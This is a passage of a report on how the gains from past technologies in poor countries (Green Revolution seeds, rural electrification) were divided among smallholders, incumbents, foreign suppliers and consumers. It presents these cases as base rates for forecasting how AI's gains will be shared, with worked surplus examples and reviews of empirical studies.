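# Who gained from past technologies in low-income economies: base rates for forecasting AI

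## What is being forecast, and how can past technologies help?

Since the mid-twentieth century, poor countries have adopted cereal varieties that respond strongly to fertiliser and water, electricity lines to villages, mobile phones, mobile money (accounts that people run from a phone, depositing and withdrawing cash through local agents), and cotton seed with a patented gene for insect resistance. Each technology created value, and economists have argued over who kept it. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now spreading through the same countries, mostly as generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that writes text or code on request.

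The forecast concerns how much of each unit of value that AI creates in a low-income economy will go to smallholders, incumbents, foreign suppliers and consumers. "Low-income" is used loosely here to include Kenya and India, which the World Bank classifies one step up, as lower-middle-income. AI has arrived too recently for anyone to have measured this division across a whole poor economy. Earlier technologies have a longer record, and forecasters have a well-regarded method for using such records, though its weaknesses are most serious when there are few past cases.

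### Four groups that overlap

A smallholder is a farmer who works a small plot largely with family labour. Researchers often set the limit at two hectares, as a report on African maize markets for DfID, Britain's former aid ministry, did. The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) estimated in 2025 that farms below that size produce nearly 60% of the food in low- and lower-middle-income countries. By the FAO's count, they make up 85% of the world's 579 million farms but only 9% of its farmland.

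An incumbent is a domestic firm, trader, landowner or network operator already established when the technology arrives. Incumbents often have the capital to move first and sometimes the influence to hold others back. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, cite evidence that larger firms are more likely to have political connections and to survive, but less likely to innovate. A foreign supplier is a firm based abroad that owns or sells the technology, or owns the local company that does. For AI, these are mostly American and Chinese model developers. Consumers are everyone who buys the technology or something it has made cheaper.

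These groups overlap, most of all in the countryside, because smallholders eat what they grow. Barrett (2008), in *Smallholder market participation*, modelled when such households buy or sell grain. Getting grain to and from a market costs money, so a farm household sells at slightly below the market price and buys at slightly above it. If the household values grain at a price between the two, it neither buys nor sells. A smallholder can therefore be a net seller of maize, a net buyer, or outside the market, and the DfID report classed most smallholders in sub-Saharan Africa as net buyers.

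When a new technology lowers the price of a crop, who gains depends partly on whether a family buys or sells it. If better seed on other people's farms lowers the price of maize from 3,000 shillings a bag to 2,500, a family that harvests ten bags and eats twelve saves 1,000 shillings on the two it buys. A neighbour who harvests twenty bags and eats twelve loses 4,000 on the eight she sells, unless her own harvest has grown too.

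Assigning gains by role avoids double counting. Smallholders' farm earnings count under smallholders, while their savings as buyers of food or airtime count under consumers. The smallholder figure therefore understates the total gains of smallholder families. Profits are divided by ownership, so if foreign investors own half of a phone operator, half its profit counts under incumbents and half under foreign suppliers. Governments, which take taxes and licence fees from the same gains, fit none of the four groups. Neither do landless labourers, whose wages can rise or fall.

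### How a surplus divides

Surplus is the value a technology creates above its cost. Users' surplus is the part they keep after paying, and suppliers' surplus is their profit. Suppose a village has 100 households, each wanting one subscription to a service. The household that values it most would pay up to 100 shillings, and the most that others would pay falls evenly to zero. Supplying each household costs 20 shillings.

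If one firm controls the service, it sets the price that maximizes its profit. At a price p, 100 − p households buy and the firm makes p − 20 on each, so its profit is (p − 20) × (100 − p). Profit is highest at p = 60, where 40 households buy and the firm earns 40 × 40 = 1,600 shillings. These buyers value the service at 60 to 100 shillings, so they gain 20 each on average, or 800 in total. Another 40 households value it at 20 to 60 shillings, which is more than it costs to supply, but they go without and miss out on a total gain of 800. If rivals enter and the price falls to cost, 80 households buy at 20 shillings and gain 3,200 in total. With a price cap of 40 shillings, 60 households buy and gain 1,800.

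| Market | Price | Households served | Users keep | Supplier keeps | Lost | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly | 60 | 40 | 800 | 1,600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| Price cap | 40 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 200 | 2,400 |
| Full competition | 20 | 80 | 3,200 | 0 | 0 | 1,600 |

The technology is the same in every row, and only the market structure differs. Users keep a third of the realised surplus under the monopoly, three-fifths under the cap and all of it under competition. Ownership determines who receives the supplier's share. If foreigners own half of the monopoly, users, local owners and foreign owners each get 800 shillings.

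The arithmetic overstates how far competition lowers prices. A phone company or an AI developer spends heavily before it serves anybody, and a price equal to the cost of one more user never recovers that spending, so real competitors have to charge more than the price in the bottom row. Even so, the division of gains from a past technology depended partly on the patents, licences and rival firms of that time and place, so anyone who applies it to AI is making a guess about market structure, whether they say so or not.

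Revenue, which companies and newspapers report, does not measure the gain to either suppliers or users, because it includes the supplier's costs and leaves out whatever users would have paid above the price. In the table, revenue is lowest where the total gain is highest, and it is the same under the monopoly and the cap, although users gain more than twice as much under the cap.

For generative AI, the gap between value and revenue looks very large. In March 2026, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked about 2,000 American adults whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The proportion who refused each sum gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value, $124.50 a month. Across 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year for Americans alone, against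 worldwide consumer revenue of about $14.2 billion. Nguyen's web page *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the same measure, put the figure at $183 billion in July 2026. The estimate may be too high because the choices were hypothetical, but it also leaves out any value above $500, a sum that 12% refused. It covers a rich country, so it tells us little about what chatbots would be worth to a Malawian maize farmer.

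### Average gain, share of the gain, inequality

In the same survey, users valued chatbots at a mean of $124.50 a month but a median of $11.40, because a minority of heavy users valued them very highly. An average can therefore be a poor guide to what a typical user gains. Debates about technology in poor countries often fail to distinguish the average gain, a group's share of the gain, and the effect on inequality, even though a technology can improve one and worsen another.

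Suppose a technology adds 120 to the joint income of a smallholder who earns 100 and a trader who earns 1,000. The average gain is 60, however they split it. If the smallholder gets 20, a sixth of the gain, the trader's income falls from ten times hers to about nine times. Relative inequality has fallen, even though the gap in money has grown from 900 to 980. If she gets only 5, the ratio rises above ten. A group catches up in relative terms when its share of the gain is larger than its original share of income, which for the smallholder is about 9%. A technology can therefore reduce relative inequality in a village even when most of the gain goes to the better-off.

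### How economists measure a gain

The gain from a technology is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, and comparing farmers who own phones with farmers who don't is a poor way to estimate it, because the phone owners were probably richer to begin with.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign access to a technology by lot. With enough participants, the groups with and without access are alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from the technology, apart from chance. Bishop, Burgess and Zipfel (2023), in *Technology and Development*, describe a trial in Pakistan in which researchers offered a new cutting tool free to a random subset of the firms that make soccer balls. The tool reduced waste for nearly all firms, but few adopted it. The firms paid their cutters by the piece, so the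 cutters earned less while they learned to use the tool and gained nothing from the material saved. When the researchers paid workers for showing that they could use the tool, adoption rose significantly. In this case, how the gain was divided within the firm determined whether there was much gain.

Researchers can seldom assign power lines or phone masts by lottery. A natural experiment instead relies on an accident of geography, timing or rules. If a government wires every village with more than 1,000 residents, then villages of 990 and 1,010 people should be similar apart from the electricity, so comparing them is close to running a lottery. The comparison fails if the accident wasn't an accident, or if officials used the same cut-off to decide where to build schools, because researchers would then credit electricity with the effect of schooling. Both methods can also miss economy-wide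 effects, the changes in prices, wages and rivals' sales that reach people who never use the technology. This is one of several reasons why careful studies of the same technology disagree.

### Base rates and the outside view

A base rate is how often, or by how much, an outcome occurred in comparable past cases, which are called the reference class. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) gave the example of someone predicting the sales of a new novel. The forecaster knows about this novel's author, style and plot, and also knows how novels usually sell. The two psychologists argued that people rely on the first kind of knowledge even when it is scanty, and that neglecting the second is perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction.

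In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman tells the story behind the "outside view", a forecast based on the record of similar cases. In the 1970s he led a team writing a school textbook in Israel, and after a year he asked the members how much longer they needed. Everyone guessed between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert realised that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and finished eight years later. Kahneman calls such a close match a fluke, and claims only that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

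Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned this into a procedure for large building projects. The planner picks a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, establishes the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project within it. On average, past rail projects had cost 44.7% more and attracted 51.4% fewer passengers than forecast. Starting from the base rate has since become standard advice. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of test and training environments, instructs its AI forecasting agents to establish the base rate before they turn to the specifics.

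A forecast should also take account of what is particular to the case. Kahneman and Tversky's rule is to start at the average for similar cases and move towards one's own estimate in proportion to how predictable such cases are. If books of a type sell 4,000 copies on average, an editor expects this one to sell 12,000, and the index of predictability is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000 = 8,800. For AI, the equivalent of the editor's estimate is one based on AI's special features, such as the small number of firms that own the best models. The less anyone can predict from such features, the closer the forecast should stay to the historical average.

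It is hard to average the gains from technologies as different as rice seed and chatbots. Kahneman and Tversky met the same difficulty with new products, whose development costs are not comparable, and suggested forecasting the percentage by which costs will overrun, which can be compared across projects. Similarly, we can forecast how AI's gains will be divided instead of how many dollars it will add. We can't infer AI's value to Kenya from any past technology, but every one of them had users and suppliers who divided the gains, so we can compare their shares.

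Past technologies may not be similar enough to AI to be a useful guide. In *Reference class forecasting*, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues reviewed 61 studies of forecasting from similar past cases and found generally favourable results, with clear exceptions. The method improved cost forecasts for 420 Turkish building projects, but a researcher who followed a multi-billion-kroner Danish project saw no improvement. In one comparison, it beat rival methods only when the past projects closely resembled the new one. Narrowing the class to closer matches leaves fewer cases, and for something truly new it leaves none. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so cost estimators have to use other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Anyone forecasting AI is in roughly the same position.

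The claim that AI is unlike anything before it may reflect a common bias. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) found that decision makers have a strong tendency to see their problems as unique. But Flyvbjerg concedes that the outside view may miss outcomes beyond all precedent, and says that choosing a reference class is harder for unfamiliar technologies. That choice can largely determine the forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a model that uses the history of attempts at transformative technologies to estimate when AI with broadly human abilities will arrive. Its central estimates range from the 2030s to the middle of the century, depending heavily on what counts as one attempt and on how fast research inputs grow.

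That model uses Laplace's rule of succession, which also shows why a few cases make a weak base rate. If something happened in s of n past cases, the rule estimates its chance next time as (s + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose, for illustration, that users kept most of the surplus from three of four technologies. The rule gives 4/6, or 67%, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 95%. With thirty of forty, the estimate would be 74% and the range roughly 60% to 86%.

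The four cases provide somewhat less evidence than four independent cases would. Mobile money runs on mobile networks, often with the same operator and regulator, so the two technologies are closer to one and a half observations than to two. Economists also have more reason to study technologies that spread than tools that farmers dropped after a season, which biases the reference class towards success. Forecasters have more evidence on the speed of adoption because, as Acemoglu and colleagues note, Comin and Hobijn have assembled data on the diffusion of many technologies. There is no comparable collection on how gains were divided, only a few well-studied cases.

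Pooling those cases can still produce a central estimate for AI, but Kahneman and Tversky warned that sparse data cannot give reliable estimates of extreme outcomes. They also reported that when people state a range they are 98% sure of, the truth typically falls outside it more than a quarter of the time.

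## Who gained from the Green Revolution?

The Green Revolution was a rapid rise in cereal harvests in developing countries from the mid-1960s, when farmers in Asia and Latin America switched to high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice and used more fertiliser and water. Most economists accept that it raised average incomes but have disagreed for decades about whose incomes rose.

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall. Large doses of fertiliser make their ears so heavy that the plants topple over, which limits how much fertiliser can raise yields. Breeders produced short varieties with stiff straw, which stay upright and put more of their energy into grain and less into stalk and leaves. *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) notes that field studies typically find the new varieties yield at least 50% more than traditional ones with the same inputs, and fertiliser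 widens the gap.

### Seeds that nobody owned

Philanthropists and governments paid for the first of these varieties. The Rockefeller Foundation had funded wheat breeding in Mexico since the 1940s, under Norman Borlaug. In 1960 the International Rice Research Institute opened in the Philippines, with money from the Ford and Rockefeller foundations and national aid agencies. The donors wanted to prevent famine, and the American government also feared peasant revolutions in Asia. The institute worked on a larger scale than national programmes had attempted. In its early years its breeders made over 2,500 crosses a year, while India's national rice programme made a few dozen around 1960.

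National programmes later bred most of the new seed, often from the international centres' plants. *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001) counts more than 8,000 varieties of 11 food crops released between 1965 and 1998. International centres made the crosses for 36% of them, and national programmes bred another 22% that had a centre's variety among their ancestors. Private firms bred less than 5%, all of them hybrid maize, sorghum or millet. Firms can profit from hybrids because yields drop when farmers replant the harvested grain, so farmers have to buy fresh seed.

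Ordinary wheat and rice do not have this drawback. A farmer could keep part of the harvest for sowing or sell it to a neighbour, and much of the new seed spread from farm to farm like this. The centres also put their varieties in the public domain, so no foreign firm could collect royalties on them, as one later did on patented cotton seed. Donors and taxpayers had already paid for the breeding, so the market for these seeds resembled the village under full competition, where the price covers only the cost of supply. Foreign companies could still profit from the fertiliser, pesticides and pumps that farmers bought to use with the seed, but the main studies do not report those profits separately.

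### What the seeds added to yields and incomes

Countries that adopted the seeds quickly may also have had better governments, so a simple comparison of fast and slow adopters would be misleading. Gollin and colleagues instead used the dates when the international centres released their first high-yielding variety of each crop. These were 1965 for wheat and 1966 for rice and maize, but only the early 1980s for millet, sorghum and cassava. The dates depended on the breeders' progress and had little to do with any one country's growth prospects. Using data on 90 developing countries from 1945 to 2010, they compared 16 such crops with one another and with nine minor crops, such as fonio and quinoa, that breeders had done little work on. Before a release, yields of the two sets moved in parallel. Ten years after it, yields of the improved crops were 9% higher relative to the others, and after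 forty years they were 75% higher.

They then applied these gains to the crops each country grew in the early 1960s. Countries that grew rice or wheat had a lot to gain early, while those that grew cassava had little. By 2010 the varieties had raised food-crop yields in the average country by 44%, not counting any shift of land and labour towards the improved crops. Countries that specialised in wheat, rice and maize grew at much the same rate as the rest until about 1975, then started to grow faster.

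On these estimates, a Green Revolution that began ten years later would have left income per head in the developing world 17% lower in 2010, a loss of $1,273. For today's least developed countries, the loss would have been $392. If it had never happened, income per head would have been 51% lower, though the economists call this scenario somewhat implausible because commercial or national breeders might well have developed similar varieties eventually. In an earlier version of the paper, Gollin and colleagues used differences in how well climates suit each crop to estimate that every ten-point rise in adoption raised income by about 15%. At that rate, a 50-point rise would double income, which roughly matches the 51% figure. But the same three people wrote both versions, and comparisons between countries leave out changes in world prices because these affect every country at once.

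Much of this effect arises outside farming, which helps explain why it is so large for a change in cereal yields. Suppose half of all workers grow food, and a factory worker produces one and a half times the national average. If yields rise by 10% and people eat as much as before, about 45% of workers can now feed everyone. The remaining 4.5% of the workforce can move to factories, which raises national income by about 7%. In the data, farm employment fell where yields rose most. Families there also had fewer children, and the smaller number of dependants explains about a fifth of the gain in income per head. Part of the gain therefore went to people who had left farming, and a survey of farms would miss them.

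### How the gain passed from farmers to consumers

When many farmers adopt a better seed, they grow more grain, the price falls, and some of their gain passes to grain buyers. Evenson, a Yale economist, described this process in a paper for the FAO.

Suppose 100 farms in a market closed to trade each spend 600 shillings to grow 10 bags of rice and sell them at 100 shillings a bag, for a profit of 400 shillings. With the new variety and its fertiliser, a farm spends 630 shillings and grows 12 bags. People don't eat much more rice when it gets cheaper, so suppose also that every 1% of extra rice lowers the price by 2%.

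When 25 farms adopt, output rises by 5% and the price falls to 90. Adopters now earn 12 × 90 − 630 = 450 shillings. The other 75 farms still grow 10 bags each but earn 300, a quarter less than before, so they are better off adopting too. As they do, the price keeps falling. Once all 100 farms have the seed, rice sells at 60 and each farm earns 90. Nobody goes back to the old seed, because at that price it would earn them nothing.

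| Situation | Price | Adopter earns | Non-adopter earns | Change for all farmers | Change for consumers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody adopts | 100 | – | 400 | – | – |
| 25 adopt, closed market | 90 | 450 | 300 | −6,250 | +10,250 |
| All adopt, closed market | 60 | 90 | – | −31,000 | +44,000 |
| 25 adopt, world price fixed | 100 | 570 | 400 | +4,250 | 0 |

When every farm adopts the seed, consumers save 40 shillings on each of the 1,000 bags they already bought and gain an average of 20 shillings on each of the extra 200. Their gain exceeds the total gain, so farmers as a group lose the difference. The bottom row shows a small country that trades freely, so its harvest does not affect the price. Farmers with the seed keep the whole gain there, and those without it lose nothing.

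Most real markets lay somewhere between these extremes, and several things made them better for farmers than the closed market in the example. Populations were growing fast and ate much of the extra grain. In some countries the price rose, but more slowly than it would have without the seeds, so buyers still gained. Smallholders who eat most of their rice also lose little when its price drops, and those who buy more than they sell gain. But with trade, better seeds in one country can hurt farmers in another. When Chinese farmers adopt better rice, for example, Indonesian rice farmers lose, while consumers in both countries gain.

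Evenson used a model of world food markets from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) to estimate how much the seeds lowered prices. He removed the contribution of plant breeding in developing countries since 1965, kept the progress that rich countries made, and let prices, planting and trade adjust. In the simulation, food-crop prices in 2000 were 35% to 66% higher than they actually were, which implies that the seeds made food crops between a quarter and two-fifths cheaper. Prices were 29% to 61% higher for wheat, half of which grows in rich countries, and 80% to 124% higher for rice, which poor countries mostly grow themselves. Evenson and Gollin reported that, in the same simulation, the proportion of malnourished young children was six to eight percentage points higher in developing countries and 12 to 15 points higher in South Asia.

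This is a simulation that takes its supply and demand responses from other studies. The width of the price range reflects an assumption about how much other farm progress would have been lost along with the seeds, so it is not a statistical margin of error. Evenson also slightly overstates his result when he writes that the higher prices would have more than cancelled the actual fall of about 35% between 1965 and 2000. Without the seeds, a price that fell from 100 to 65 would have ended between 88 and 108, so his claim is true only near the top of his range.

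Evenson and Gollin, in *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*, conclude that consumers generally benefited from cheaper food, while farmers benefited only where their costs fell by more than prices did. That rule is slightly too strict, because farmers can also gain by selling more. In the example, an early adopter's cost per bag falls by 7.5 shillings and the price by 10, but the adopter still comes out ahead by selling two more bags. If the price falls by 40 shillings, selling two more bags comes nowhere near making up the loss.

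### Farmers who had no suitable seed

Unlike the 75 late farms in the example, many real farmers could not adopt when they chose to, because nobody had bred a variety for their land. A plant variety bred for one climate, soil and set of pests tends to do poorly in others. Evenson and Gollin note that in the United States, hybrid maize reached farmers in Alabama some 20 years after farmers in Iowa first planted it. The delay arose mainly because Iowa's hybrids were of no use in Alabama, so farmers there had to wait for a local breeding programme. While they waited, falling costs elsewhere lowered the prices they received.

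Something similar happened in sub-Saharan Africa on a much larger scale. In the 1960s and 1970s, breeders tried to save time by bringing in varieties from Asia and Latin America instead of starting from plants adapted to African conditions. Farmers planted little of what was on offer, except for wheat. More suitable varieties arrived only in the 1980s, after breeders had worked specifically on African crops and growing conditions.

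Pests and diseases mattered in Asia too. In India, the first generation of short rice would have covered only about 35% of the rice area. Later generations, bred to resist local diseases, insects and other stresses, raised that to more than 80%.

Evenson estimates that African farmers received about 10% as much growth from plant breeding as Asian farmers in the 1960s and 1970s, and 30% as much over the whole period to 2000. They still faced falling world crop prices. He describes many of the world's poorest families as "technologically trapped", with little access to better seed and no protection from cheaper grain grown elsewhere. In remote villages, where transport costs weakened the effect of world prices on local ones, farmers probably lost less and people who bought food gained less.

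Evenson and Gollin attribute most of Africa's poor showing to the seeds, though they accept that institutions failed too. African governments were already spending as much on agricultural research and extension, relative to the value of farm output, as Asian ones, which supports their view that much of the money went into the wrong varieties. Adoption also picked up once better varieties existed. Gollin and colleagues cite scattered evidence that it rose as much in the 2000s as in the previous four decades. But the umbrella body of the international breeding centres commissioned the 2001 study, and it had an interest in the conclusion that Africa had lacked better breeding. Water, roads and credit were also scarce in much of Africa, and the data on varieties cannot rule out these shortages as causes.

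### Did the large farmers take it all?

The economist Keith Griffin and the political scientist Francine Frankel were among the critics who argued in the 1970s that the new seeds were making the countryside more unequal. *The Green Revolution Reconsidered* (Hazell and Ramasamy, 1991) summarises their argument that large farmers adopted the seeds first, and that small farmers then faced lower grain prices and higher input prices. The critics also argued that landowners, seeing more profit in farming, raised rents, forced out tenants, bought out smaller neighbours and replaced labourers with machines. Some also concluded that absolute poverty had grown.

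Farmers could sow the new seeds as easily on a tenth of a hectare as on ten hectares, so in principle the seeds favoured neither small farms nor large ones. But wells and tractors come in large units, and small farmers reported more difficulty getting credit and fertiliser. They also had good reason to wait, because a failed harvest does more harm to a poor family. Bishop and colleagues credit the economists Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig, among others, with finding that experimenting is less risky for poor farmers when they share the cost with others. In many places, larger farmers in effect tested the seeds while smaller ones waited to see the results.

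This explains much of the disagreement between early and late surveys. A researcher who visits when a quarter of the farms have adopted sees the situation in the second row of the table, where adopters are ahead and everyone else is losing ground. If the early adopters are the larger farmers, the researcher correctly reports rising inequality. A few years later the other farmers have adopted and the gap has narrowed. National figures are just as sensitive to dates. Montek Ahluwalia found that rural poverty in India declined almost steadily between 1967/68 and 1977/78. Griffin and Ajit Ghose had reached the opposite conclusion from comparable data for 1960/61 to 1973/74. Early studies also tended to overlook what poor families saved on food, and to blame the seeds for the effects of population growth and tractors.

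North Arcot, a rice district in the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, provides the best test because researchers returned to the same villages. The average farm was 1.2 hectares, and about a third of rural households were landless labourers. A team from Cambridge and Madras universities first surveyed 11 villages in 1973/74, when the new rice varieties were just beginning to spread. Official statistics put 39% of the rice area under these varieties, but the team found only about 13%. The official figures, evidently too high in the early years, rose from 3% in 1966/67 to 47% in 1975/76 and 93% in 1983/84.

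Hazell and Ramasamy's team surveyed the same villages in 1982/83, a year of severe drought, and repeated the work the following year. Rice yields in the district had risen by about 50% between the mid-1960s and the late 1970s. After an initial lag, nearly all farmers had adopted the new rice varieties, and Hazell and Ramasamy found that small farmers and landless labourers had gained proportionally as much as large farmers. The anthropologist John Harriss, who had worked in the villages in the early 1970s, returned to do his own fieldwork and largely agreed.

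That is a strong answer to the claim that the poor got nothing, but when all incomes rise by the same proportion, richer people still gain more money. A landowner who earns five times as much as a labourer gets five-sixths of their combined gain. The money gap between them grows while relative inequality stays the same, so the critics and their opponents could both have been right about that village.

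The evidence from North Arcot has gaps. The two teams interviewed different households, so their surveys cannot show what happened to a particular smallholder who adopted the seeds late. One who had to sell land during the bad years would not have caught up afterwards, which was part of what the critics feared. There was no comparison district without the seeds, and farmers expanded their irrigation in the same decade. Researchers have since returned to the area, but in fewer villages. *The Green Revolution and Poverty in Northern Tamil Nadu* (2020), a synthesis of five rounds of fieldwork between 1972 and 2014, records that the number of villages studied fell from 11 to three and then to one.

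Other Asian studies that Hazell and Ramasamy review had similar findings. In villages across several countries, small and large farmers did not differ significantly in how fast they adopted the new seeds. In the Muda region of Malaysia, real income per head rose by 70% between 1967 and 1974. Landless rice workers gained 97%, even though farmers had switched entirely to tractors for preparing the land. Landowning households gained even more. Muda also got a large irrigation project in those years, so not all of these gains can be attributed to the seeds. In the Indian Punjab, families with smaller holdings gained relatively more than those with larger ones. Hired labourers found more work, but their real wages did not rise.

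*Did the Green Revolution Concentrate Incomes?* (Freebairn, 1995) is a quantitative study of the research reports. In his working paper, Freebairn asked which generalisations about incomes 25 years of research could support, and why researchers had interpreted the same technology so differently. A count of the reports' conclusions is a poor base rate on its own because it gives a survey from the first few seasons as much weight as one from ten years later. Adding more surveys of early adopters would only repeat the same mistake.

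Village surveys also miss what happens between villages. Some rice districts got suitable seeds late or not at all. Cristina David and Keijiro Otsuka, who studied this unequal access, noted that labourers there can avoid falling behind if they are able to move. Evenson points out that when labourers leave such a village, more of the burden falls on the land and the family labour tied to it, because these cannot move. A small owner-farmer with dry fields then loses by selling at a lower price, while a landless neighbour who can travel to the irrigated districts for work may do better.

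Jobs outside farming also helped. Hayami and Ruttan (1984), in *The Green Revolution*, argued that more productive seeds were necessary for combining growth with equity, but that rapid growth in rural incomes also depends on demand for labour in the rest of the economy. According to studies that Hazell and Ramasamy cite, the extra business that a richer farm sector creates nearby was nearly as important for rural Asia as the direct effect on farms. The extra business did not particularly favour the poor. In Muda, the indirect benefits went disproportionately to households outside farming, many of them already fairly well off.

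### How the gains divided

The case is strongest for consumers, who probably received the largest share of the gains. Economic theory predicts this, and real crop prices did fall. The main uncertainty is how much of the fall the new seeds caused. Cheaper food matters most to poor families, who spend more of their income on it. Hazell (2003) reports that the proportion of Asians in poverty fell from nearly three in five in 1975 to less than one in three in 1995, and credits much of the steady decline in rural India's poverty to agricultural growth and cheaper food. Asia was also industrialising, so this is better evidence that the Green Revolution reduced poverty than of how much it did.

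Whether smallholders gained depended on their land. Those with water and a suitable variety gained, often a few years after their larger neighbours. Confidence in this finding is moderate because the evidence comes from a handful of Asian districts. Those without a suitable variety lost income as sellers when crop prices fell, but many of them, especially in Africa, recovered part of the loss by buying cheaper food. There is little doubt about this mechanism, but nobody has measured the net effect on those families nearly as carefully as the North Arcot surveys were done.

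Among incumbents, larger landowners gained about as much as smallholders proportionally and far more in money, again on moderate evidence. Evidence from Muda suggests that traders and other local businesses also did well, but the evidence on them is thinner. Landless labourers gained in all three places that researchers studied closely, more consistently from extra work than from higher wages.

Foreign suppliers almost certainly earned nothing on the Green Revolution's wheat and rice seeds, and they earned an unknown amount on fertiliser and machinery. Foreign grain farmers lost business. In Evenson's simulation, rich countries would have exported 27% to 30% more food crops to poor ones without the seeds.

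## Who gained from rural electrification?

Farmers who planted the new rice on well-watered land had more grain by the next harvest, whereas a family with a new electricity connection has light the same evening but must buy everything else that runs on the power and find a way to earn money from it. Estimates of what poor rural households gain from a connection range from a large rise in employment to no detectable change. This makes electrification the hardest case for the view that a useful technology enriches whoever it reaches.

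About 800 million people had no electricity in 2018. Burlig and Preonas (2024), in *Out of the Darkness and into the Light*, cite a projection that connecting everyone by 2030 would cost $49 billion a year.

### Large gains in South Africa and Brazil

Apartheid governments supplied electricity to white towns and commercial farms but left most Black households without it, especially in the homelands, the territories they had set aside for Black South Africans. After the 1994 election, the national utility, Eskom, committed to connecting 300,000 households a year free of charge. *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment* (Dinkelman 2010) studies 1,816 communities in the former homelands of KwaZulu-Natal province. A fifth of them got an electrification project between the 1996 and 2001 censuses. Compared directly with the rest, these communities show no gain in women's jobs and a loss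 of men's. But Eskom was extending a grid built around farms and towns that were losing jobs at the time, so the direct comparison understates electricity's effect on employment.

Dinkelman used the slope of the land to estimate how electrification affected women's employment. Power lines cost more to build on steep ground, so Eskom tended to wire flatter communities first. A community on land ten degrees steeper than another in the same district was about 8 percentage points less likely to get a project, and the share of its women with jobs grew by about 0.7 points less. If the difference in projects explains all of the difference in employment, a project raises women's employment by 0.7 ÷ 0.08, or about 9 points. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument. Dividing by 0.08 also magnifies errors. If flat land had added half a point to women's employment for some other reason,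 such as better roads, the estimate would have been about six points too high.

A nine-point rise in women's employment is large where only 7% of women had jobs. In the median community, it means 41 women working instead of 18, though the plausible range for the rise is 5 to 35 points. Newly wired households cooked more with electricity and less with wood, which probably freed some of the women's time. In a separate analysis of household surveys, Dinkelman found that where electric lighting spread at the average rate, women's wages fell by roughly 20% and their earnings did not change, while men's earnings rose by 16%.

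Bensch, Gotz and Peters (2020), in *Effects of rural electrification on employment*, reanalysed Dinkelman's study and found that slope predicts employment even in areas without electricity, where it should make no difference. They also found that slope affects roads, and that it predicts Eskom's choices too weakly to support a firm estimate. Dinkelman had anticipated some of these problems. She found no link between slope and job growth among communities that already had power before 1996, and her result was similar in communities without main roads.

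Dinkelman's own figures give another reason for caution about the slope method. It puts the extra growth in adult population at 380%, while a direct comparison gives 17%. It also implies that the share of adults with a high-school education rose about as much as women's employment did. Dinkelman argues that newcomers cannot explain all the new jobs. Electricity may well attract people, but effects that large suggest that flat communities were also changing for other reasons. Haveresch, Ankel-Peters and Bensch, in *A Slippery Slope*, reviewed other studies that use terrain as an instrument and concluded that such problems are likely to be systematic, because terrain affects so much of economic life.

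Other studies are consistent with Dinkelman's findings but not conclusive. *Rural electrification, gender and the labor market* (2018) reports that electrification raised the annual incomes of men and women in paid work in both India and South Africa, but its methods cannot fully rule out that the households that connected were already becoming better off. *Access to Electricity and Gendered Labor Allocation* cites studies from Nicaragua and Guatemala in which women did more paid work.

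Lipscomb, Mobarak and Barham (2013), in *Development Effects of Electrification*, studied Brazil from 1960 to 2000. They simulated how the grid would have spread if geography alone had determined costs, and used the simulation to predict which counties got power. They reported large gains, including higher housing values and a higher score on the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. For years this was among the best evidence that electricity has long-term benefits.

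The original study of Brazil's grid has not held up well. Ankel-Peters, Bensch and Vance (2026), in *Comment on "Development Effects of Electrification"* (forthcoming in the same journal), reran its simulation many times because it has a random element. In most runs, the simulated grid predicted the real one too poorly to be useful. They also found coding errors. Brazil created about 1,000 municipalities in the 1990s, and the original team had no comparable earlier data for them. When the team averaged municipalities into counties, its formula in effect gave the new ones a score of zero. In one southern county, the schooling score for 2000 came out at 0.53 instead of 0.79.

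The *Supplemental Appendix* by Ankel-Peters and colleagues shows how much this mattered. With the original outcome data and the controls that the original team favoured in a later correction, the gain on the index was statistically significant in 98 of 100 runs. With one version of the corrected data, it was significant in only 1 of 100. The housing result was significant in 3 to 67 runs, depending on the controls and on where the Amazon region is taken to begin. Large long-run gains may still have occurred in Brazil, but the original study is no longer good evidence for them.

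### What a connection was worth in Kenya

*Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (Lee, Miguel and Wolfram, 2019) reports a randomised trial in 150 communities in western Kenya that the grid had already reached. Every home was within 600 metres of a transformer, but about 95% had no connection. *Barriers to Electrification for Under Grid Households in Rural Kenya* (Lee, Brewer and colleagues) had already found low connection rates across the region, among relatively well-off households and businesses as well as poor ones. A connection cost $398, and most people in the area lived on less than $1,000 a year.

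Lee and colleagues gave households in randomly chosen communities eight weeks to connect at $284, at $171 or for free. About 1% of the control group connected at the full price, compared with 7% of households at $284, 24% at $171 and almost all when the connection was free. A demand curve joining these points with straight lines implies that households valued a connection at about $125 on average, not far from the $147 they report. Supplying a connection cost $1,226 on average in the trial. If everyone had joined, it would have cost about $739, because neighbours share poles and wires, but that is still about $590 more than the $147 average value.

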